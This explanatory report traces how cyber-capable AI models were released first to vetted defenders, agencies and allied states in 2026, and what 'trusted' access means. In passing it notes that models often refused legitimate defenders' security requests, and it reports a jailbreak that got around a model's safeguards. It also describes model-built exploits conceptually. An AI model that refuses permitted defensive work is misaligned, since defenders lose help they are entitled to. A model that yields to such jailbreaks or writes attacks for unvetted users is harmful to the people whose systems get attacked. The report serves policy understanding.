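# Which Defenders and Allied Countries Get First Access to AI Models That Can Find and Exploit Software Flaws

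## Why would a developer give a powerful model to some defenders first?

Cyber-capable models are AI models that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Since April 2026, the companies that build the strongest of these models have usually given them first to selected organisations, on the theory that those organisations can repair their software before attackers get anything similar. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access for defensive use through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had started a tiered scheme for verified defenders two months earlier. Most recipients of such models have been American or from countries allied to the United States, so companies' release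 decisions have also become a matter between states.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs firewalls and routers. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived so that the sender can resend the rest. OpenBSD's code for reading these reports dates from 1998 and keeps a list of the gaps. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. This did no harm on normal traffic, but an attacker could send a start position about two billion away from the real one. The arithmetic would then overflow, and two comparisons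 that should never both be true would be. As a result, the system deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to it, and crashed.

That message is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. Anyone able to connect to the machine could have sent it, as often as they liked. For 27 years the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no patch because the software's maker does not yet know of it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since issued a patch, which is the corrected code, but it protects a machine only once someone installs it. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it is installed on a given system.

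An attacker with the same model could have searched for this flaw in the same way. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt that essentially asked for a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to check, and produced a report with a demonstration exploit and the steps to reproduce it. A maintainer needs that report to write the patch, but an attacker could use it unchanged. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. The ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which Carlini and colleagues say made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

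A published patch protects people who install it quickly, but for a while it endangers everyone else, because the change in the code shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for flaws that developers had already fixed, given only a public catalogue number and the record of the code change. Writing one used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. One of the model's exploits, which gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

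### Holding the weights and having remote access

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Remote access means using the model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, similarly distinguishes closed-weight models, which people can reach only through interfaces the developer controls, from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

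Glasswing's participants got remote access, either from Anthropic directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Remote access lets a developer attach conditions, block particular requests and close accounts. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), organisations that joined later had to meet its security requirements before they could use the model. A government can also order a developer to cut off access. Anthropic has disclosed a US export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order could not work on weights that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also strip the safeguards out of their own copies.

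Only remote access lets the developer keep choosing who uses the model. Withdrawing access prevents future use, but users keep the flaws and exploits they have already found with the model.

### What Mythos Preview could do in April 2026

Exploiting a flaw takes much more than finding it. A demonstration of a bug may only crash a program, whereas a full exploit gives the attacker control. A month before the launch, Anthropic's researchers had described their then-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues then reran an earlier experiment with flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

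That experiment left out the browser's sandbox, an outer layer that confines any damage, so not all of the 181 would have worked against a real Firefox. In a separate case, the model chained four vulnerabilities into an attack that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In a wider test on about a thousand open-source projects, the model took full control of ten fully patched programs, while the worst result from each older model was one fairly serious crash. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to run their code on someone else's machine and had a working exploit the next morning.

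These are a company's reports about its own product, but AISI also tested the model. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a chain of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had a way into. At the time, nobody had shown whether it could beat a well-defended one.

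### Why Anthropic held it back, and what Glasswing offered

Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of the primary reasons Anthropic limited its release, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports results on a new test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd built from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine inside Chrome and many other programs. Mythos Preview was able to run code of its own choosing on 21 of the 41, while no other model could do so on any of them under the same conditions.

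To sell such a model to everyone, Anthropic would have needed safeguards that block dangerous requests and let legitimate ones through. It did not have them in April, and in June it wrote that it still had not developed them and that, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. Such safeguards are hard to build because, as in the OpenBSD example, the same prompt could start a defensive search or an attack. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. In the meantime, it could keep Mythos Preview to itself or limit access to users it trusted instead of filtering requests.

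Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its model to give their defenders "a head start", according to the programme's page, *Claude Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; Apple; the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom; Cisco, which makes network equipment; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and the programme has grown considerably since. Participants could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments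 of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

### The argument for a head start

A head start is a period when chosen defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. The case for creating one begins with the claim that attackers will get similar tools whatever any single developer does. In spring 2026 this was a forecast. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards.

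The forecast has held up well. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well above that trend. In September, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cyber risk for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines such a model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover zero-days in many well-defended systems and build exploits for them without human guidance. OpenAI also opened advanced security work to a small group of testers first and to a wider set of defenders later.

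AISI had meanwhile built a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and costing about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' capabilities, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

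Attackers care more about models without working safeguards, which are mostly open-weight. In July, AISI found that the best of these performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By December it had a newer example. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Moonshot AI model, whose weights have been public since November, matched what Anthropic's Mythos 5 could do in June on three simulated networks. On AISI's numbers, restriction gave defenders months of extra time, which is little help to those who need years. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in June by arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restriction was pointless, citing a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and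 New Zealand.

According to this argument, defenders need those months because fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. When Mythos Preview launched, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Anthropic was having human experts check the most severe findings before it told the maintainers, partly to avoid overwhelming volunteers with reports. Maintainers then have to write, test and ship a fix. Attackers don't have to wait for these steps and may need only one working flaw. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows 90 days plus another 45, or about four and a half months, before it publishes a flaw's details. If attackers can run a comparable model four to seven months after defenders, defenders have time for roughly one round of finding and fixing.

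These two claims imply that the order of release matters. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can immediately use the flaws it finds, while repairs take months. If nobody gets it, comparable open-weight models appear months later and the old flaws are still there. Giving the model to defenders first lets them use those months to make repairs.

Carlini and colleagues add a reason to think the danger is temporary. When researchers first ran fuzzers (programs that feed software random input and watch for crashes) at scale, people feared that attackers would gain most. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence, and Carlini's team expects language models to end up favouring defenders too. This seems plausible in the long run but less comforting for the next year or two, because turning a fuzzer's crash into an attack still took rare skill, while Mythos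 Preview can both find flaws and exploit them. Carlini's team also says attackers could come out ahead in the short term, the only period a head start covers, if developers release such models carelessly.

The argument also depends on three assumptions. The first is that the chosen defenders protect most people. Fifty organisations could conceivably do that, because much of the world runs the same few operating systems, browsers and cloud services, and Anthropic says its partners' systems make up a very large share of what attackers everywhere can target. The second is that those defenders will neither leak the tool nor use it to attack, since either would give an attacker the tool while most flaws were still unpatched. The third is that the fixes reach those who were not chosen. A hospital or bank outside the programme gains nothing until it installs a patch that the vendor has published,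 and attackers can read that patch from the day it is published.

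## Which organisations and countries have received access so far?

In April 2026, almost every organisation outside the United States was waiting for patches in this way. Since then, American organisations have almost always received the newest cyber-capable models first, with Britain usually close behind and the European Union later. OpenAI signed up foreign governments and companies faster than Anthropic did. In June, a US order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, which showed allies how quickly they could lose access. American organisations were the first to regain access to one of the models.

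### April and May 2026

All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing are based in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports around 40 early recipients, including at least two federal bodies. Anthropic's own figure is slightly higher.

Access within the US government was uneven. By late April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones, had Mythos Preview, and so did the Commerce Department's AI testing institute. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), although its job is to help civilian departments and utilities defend themselves. The NSA tested the model even though the Pentagon, which it is part of, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk"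 after a dispute over AI safeguards.

*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CISA was also testing Mythos by July, and that only a few foreign countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first. Evaluation gave them much less than Glasswing's partners got. AISI could measure how well the model attacks a simulated network, but that did not let a British water company search its own software for flaws.

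OpenAI offered a version of its model with strong safeguards for general use and a more permissive one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for defenders vetted through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In April it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 security staff from across the federal government. It was also working with state governments, and that same week it began briefing the Five Eyes countries so that they could be vetted and sign up. Axios reported that government applicants faced the same checks as commercial customers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said this approach would give more organisations access, such as local water utilities.

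OpenAI's approach was partly competitive, and Axios saw the company as taking advantage of the confusion over who in government could use Mythos. OpenAI also presented its approach as a matter of principle. When it released the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, it contrasted its policy with restricting such models to "a very small group of approved partners", in a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026).

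In May, OpenAI extended its offer to continental Europe, giving Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and other European companies access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Devdiscourse's *OpenAI Strengthens European Cybersecurity with New AI Models* (2026). It also offered the model to the European Commission, the EU's executive. By then, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times, but they had not yet discussed access to Mythos, Cyber Daily reported, citing Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier.

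### ENISA's first offer and the expansion of Glasswing

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not among Glasswing's first members, and negotiating its entry took months. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to work through terms with Anthropic. That weekend or the next, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join, which would make it the first EU agency to use Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the news on 1 June.

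Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source at ENISA who said that future access was still unconfirmed. Anthropic and ENISA had yet to agree on conditions and on a secure way of using the model.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new partners included operators in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors barely represented in the first group. They also included many suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first 50 partners had already found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

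Anthropic planned further expansion in the United States and overseas. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so even the enlarged programme covered well under 1% of them.

A week later the company released its next model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview, as Nolan (2026) reported on 9 June in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

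### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly tell which people using a company's account were foreign nationals. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came from the Commerce Department.

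The letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way around its safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* treats the jailbreak as more serious, a possible way to get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, so its account deserves some caution. But neither account explains very well why vetted partners also had to lose Mythos 5, since they had permission to do this kind of work and didn't need a jailbreak.

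The order named only two models, so some access continued. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported a week later that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial-security company, were among the early Glasswing members that kept Mythos Preview. OpenAI's models also stayed available, so Deutsche Telekom kept the access it had to them. On 22 June OpenAI upgraded GPT-5.5-Cyber for its vetted users, and the new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8%.

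Press reports that describe ENISA as cut off are correct about the two new models, but they probably overstate the access it had. In early June the agency had an offer but had not finished negotiating, and the Commission confirmed actual access only in September. The order therefore most likely withdrew promised access rather than existing access.

It also changed whom the Europeans had to persuade. ENISA already had a meeting arranged with Anthropic, but by 25 June the Commission had also held talks with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

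### The G7's "trusted partners" and the return of the models

Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) met for their annual summit in Evian, France. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Diplomats told Reuters that the idea would let selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the restrictions, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* in The Jerusalem Post.

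One of the diplomats said these partners could be countries or companies. A partner country's government could plausibly decide which of its own hospitals and power companies get the model. But if the partners are companies, American officials would be choosing among foreign firms one at a time, and the foreign government might have no say.

On 26 June the Commerce Department granted the first exemption, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organisations but not to allied countries or foreign firms. A source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) said there were more than 100 of these organisations, including many of America's 500 largest companies. On the same day OpenAI, which had argued against very small access lists, said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. For now, only a small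 group of vetted partners would have the model, and OpenAI had given their details to the authorities.

Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Mythos 5 became available again that day to Glasswing participants and US government organisations with prior approval. Fable 5 followed on 1 July with extra filters against jailbreaks, according to the German Marshall Fund. The trusted American organisations therefore waited two weeks for Mythos 5, and foreign partners waited at least 18 days.

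After the order was lifted, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved users, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. In late June the EU and several of its members had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and AI components, but European governments got little credit for this cooperation. At the start of July the Commission was still hoping for closer talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

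### ENISA gets Mythos 5 in September

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier, and that by the time it arrived there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

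A three-month delay is long when the whole head start may last only four to seven months. Partners that received Mythos 5 in June had it for about five months, minus the weeks of suspension, before anyone could download the comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. ENISA had it for about two. Its access to OpenAI's models reduced the loss considerably, so it is hard to say how much worse off European systems were. But anyone who got access as late as ENISA and relied on Anthropic alone would have lost more than half of the advantage.

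### Britain's AI Security Institute and Mythos 5.1

Britain started from a much better position than the EU. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and joined the US government and private testers in probing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. These arrangements were voluntary, and Britain had no power to insist on them.

In September Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic's announcement had described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company said it was working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

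Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both accounts. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request, and Anthropic appears to have complied.

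An administration official told Politico that the government made the request because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This gave American systems priority over those of one of the United States' closest allies, although Glasswing was meant to help defenders get ahead of attackers. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems slightly inconsistent with AISI's part in testing Fable 5 before its launch, though American testers may have gone first that time.

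Withholding a model from AISI also differs from withholding it from a British bank, because AISI publishes many of its test results. When its access is delayed, other countries and the American public rely more on what the companies report about themselves.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Reuters repeated the report without confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic, none of which had responded when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, with its safeguards switched off. This gives the report some indirect support, because such a test would be difficult without the developer's help.

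### NATO and the European agencies

On 17 November OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to "advanced cybersecurity models" through the alliance's Communications and Information Agency, which looks after NATO's networks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the alliance had used up to 300 billion tokens a month, so the work must have begun before the announcement. That figure is hard to interpret because it is a peak, and because an AI agent working through a large program can read the same code many times.

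NATO's access comes through Daybreak, the successor to OpenAI's spring scheme. When OpenAI updated the programme during the GPT-5.6 generation, CyberScoop described two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offered a general model with lighter safeguards, suitable for most defenders. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that was better at finding and testing vulnerabilities and refused fewer requests.

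NATO's access covers its own institutions, not the hospitals, ministries or companies of its 32 members. Some members have separate arrangements. Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and national agencies in Germany and Poland also have Daybreak, as does Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which uses it to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine is not in NATO, so access evidently does not require a formal alliance with the United States.

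ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' emergency response team, also reviewed 27 software projects using models from several companies. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws from that review and confirmed 95% of them. In Poland, the national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment, and MikroTik released fixes. Human researchers directed the Polish work and checked the findings on real systems.

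### Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states

Much less is public about access elsewhere. Anthropic's June announcement did not name the 15 or more countries in the enlarged Glasswing, so it does not show whether Japan, South Korea, India or any Gulf state was among them. Japan, a G7 member, attended the summit where the "trusted partners" idea came up, but that is not evidence that anyone there has received access to a model.

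Ordinary business with these countries went ahead. Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and announced Korean partnerships, and Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees. These deals did not include a place in Glasswing. The June order made no exception for friendly states, so it would have applied to all these countries' nationals in the same way as to Europeans.

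The United Arab Emirates has asked for a say in the rules as well as for access. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios in July that trusted and strategic partners should help shape the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### Who can use Mythos 5.2 now

Anthropic released its latest pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Like the June pair, they are one underlying model offered with two levels of access. Everyone can use Fable, whose safeguards restrict work on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This widens access compared with April, when Anthropic picked partners for a small programme,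 though the company still decides which applicants to approve. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

Since 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector have also been able to use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud built for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

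The table sets out the main recipients up to the end of November 2026.

| Country or body | Access | When | Interruption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners, about 50 | Mythos Preview | April | At least some kept it through the June order |
| US agencies | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4-Cyber on application | NSA by late April; CISA by July | CISA had no Mythos in April |
| "Trusted" US organisations, over 100 | Mythos 5 | 26 June | Anthropic had switched it off on 12 June |
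| Wider Glasswing, about 150 more in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview, subject to security checks | From 2 June | Mythos 5 unavailable from 12 to 30 June |
| Five Eyes governments | Briefings and vetting for GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | None reported |
| Britain (AISI) | Mythos Preview and Fable 5, for testing | April to June | No Mythos 5.1 in September; White House request reportedly reversed in October |
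| EU (ENISA) | OpenAI's models; Mythos 5 | OpenAI's by September; Mythos 5 in September | June offer of Mythos stalled; no Mythos 5.1 in September |
| Deutsche Telekom, BBVA and other European firms | GPT-5.5-Cyber | May | None reported |
| France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine | OpenAI's Daybreak | By November | None reported |
| NATO's core institutions | OpenAI's Daybreak | By November | None reported |
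| US public-sector security teams | Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud | 30 November | None reported |

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In December, early access extended from the models to their discoveries. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

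The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than previously planned.

On 2 December, before the public announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Britain learned of the discovery from a US briefing. Its cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the finding is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency also saw no immediate threat.

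The US government can order a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to close a foreign customer's account, as it did in June, but it cannot take back a briefing. The information in a briefing also matters to every country at once, because they all run widely used cryptography that no single vendor can patch. A government that relies on the public statement knows it should move to the newer standards sooner, but it does not know which of its present algorithms are weak, so it has little basis for deciding which systems to move first.

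## What makes a defender trusted?

Britain presumably got its briefing because American officials trust it. Companies and governments have used that word constantly since April, and they mean at least six things by it. They may mean that they have checked who an applicant is or whether it has permission to break into the systems it wants to test, or that they think its accounts would be hard to steal or that a great many people depend on its software. They may also mean only that the applicant is American, or that its government has good relations with Washington. Many defenders pass some of these tests and fail others, so the choice of test strongly affects who gets a model.

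### What each test measures

Identity is the easiest thing to verify. A developer can check an applicant's details against a passport or a company register, and then knows whom to investigate if something goes wrong. But this shows little about what the applicant intends to do. The developer can learn more by asking about purpose, because breaking into a system is usually a crime unless the owner has permitted it. However, the developer often has to take the applicant's word that they have permission, and then watch how they use the model.

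The recipient's own security matters because a thief who takes over an honest customer's account gets the same access the customer had. Places are scarce, and a recipient can pass checks on identity, purpose and security even if its work protects almost nobody, so some programmes also consider how many people depend on the recipient's systems. A company whose code runs on a billion phones can do more good with a cyber-capable model than one whose code runs on a thousand, though it isn't necessarily more honest.

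Officials use a defender's nationality and political alignment as substitutes for things they can't easily observe, such as loyalty or the chance that a court could punish misuse. Neither gives a developer direct evidence of how the defender works.

### OpenAI's identity checks and tiers

When OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber in April, it wanted to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access". In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it promised clear criteria and increasingly automated identity checks for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Access would also depend on how well OpenAI could see what a customer was doing, so customers who wanted it to keep no record of their requests, or who came through another company's platform, might face limits.

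The rules have since become more detailed. In its current guide to the programme, since renamed Daybreak, OpenAI lists four considerations: identity and trust, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen security for others. Individuals must be adults with a paid account, prove their identity, and register a physical security key, a small device that prevents someone with only a stolen password from logging in. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Neither passing the checks nor signing a contract guarantees approval.

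OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the tiers with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. With the looser safeguards for vetted defenders, the same model wrote an exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for users who had passed stronger checks, built a tool for attacking live addresses and used it to break into a test server.

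The gap between the tiers later became very wide. OpenAI tested its summer models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95% of the requests, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The general model completed 2% with the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and 1.5% without it. Most defenders don't routinely make such requests, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many had been facing high refusal rates from all the leading models.

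Individuals can apply only for Blue, which does not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model. A researcher who passes every check open to individuals therefore still gets the ordinary version. To get more access than Blue gives, an organisation needs Red approval, and then a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model.

OpenAI's criteria are public, but OpenAI still decides how to weigh them. Its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), gave priority to firms that can protect thousands or millions of others, starting with finance. Under the plan, OpenAI would work abroad with "trusted democratic allies and partners", which is a test of political alignment. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), also from OpenAI, named 17 companies that had already signed up. Most were large American companies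 and eight were banks or investment firms, a mix that an identity check alone is unlikely to have produced.

### Anthropic's estimate of who would suffer

Anthropic started with the damage an attack could do. It wrote that a successful attack on the code of any organisation it added to Glasswing in June could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that an attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure was evidently not a strict minimum, and the announcement does not explain how Anthropic calculated it.

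This way of counting favours organisations that make software over those that run it. A hospital that finds a flaw in its patient-records system protects its own patients, whereas the company that wrote the system can protect every hospital that uses it. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Glasswing was never the only route to access, and Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its Cyber Verification Program takes applications from security professionals whose work the safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic changed the system in the autumn, and since Mythos 5.1 it has had three tiers. Businesses on Anthropic's enterprise plan or its developer platform can apply for any tier, but subscribers to its other paid plans can apply only for Defense Access, according to the company's help pages. Nobody needs verification to look for flaws in their own source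 code with the generally available models, according to a version of those pages, but analysing malware or checking that an exploit works may require it.

### Nationality in the June order

The order of 12 June set all of these distinctions aside. It was an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department notifies one company that a named export now needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them.

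The ban depended only on the recipient's nationality. It covered foreign staff of American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. An engineer in Germany could have met Anthropic's security requirements on 11 June and lost access to the newest model the next day because of their nationality. Officials can apply a nationality rule overnight without knowing anything else about the people involved, which may be why they chose it when they thought they had an emergency.

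Two weeks later they replaced it with a list of approved users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Everyone else remained under the controls, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

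The reasons in Lutnick's letters were mostly about Anthropic. In the first, he cited progress in the government's talks with the company. When he lifted the remaining restrictions, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. A foreign hospital could not meet such conditions itself, so its access depended partly on whether the US government trusted the company that made the model.

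### The differential access framework

In 2025, before any of these programmes existed, researchers published a more systematic way of choosing recipients. Under this approach, which they called differential access, a developer shapes who can use AI systems with advanced cyber abilities to give defenders an advantage over attackers.

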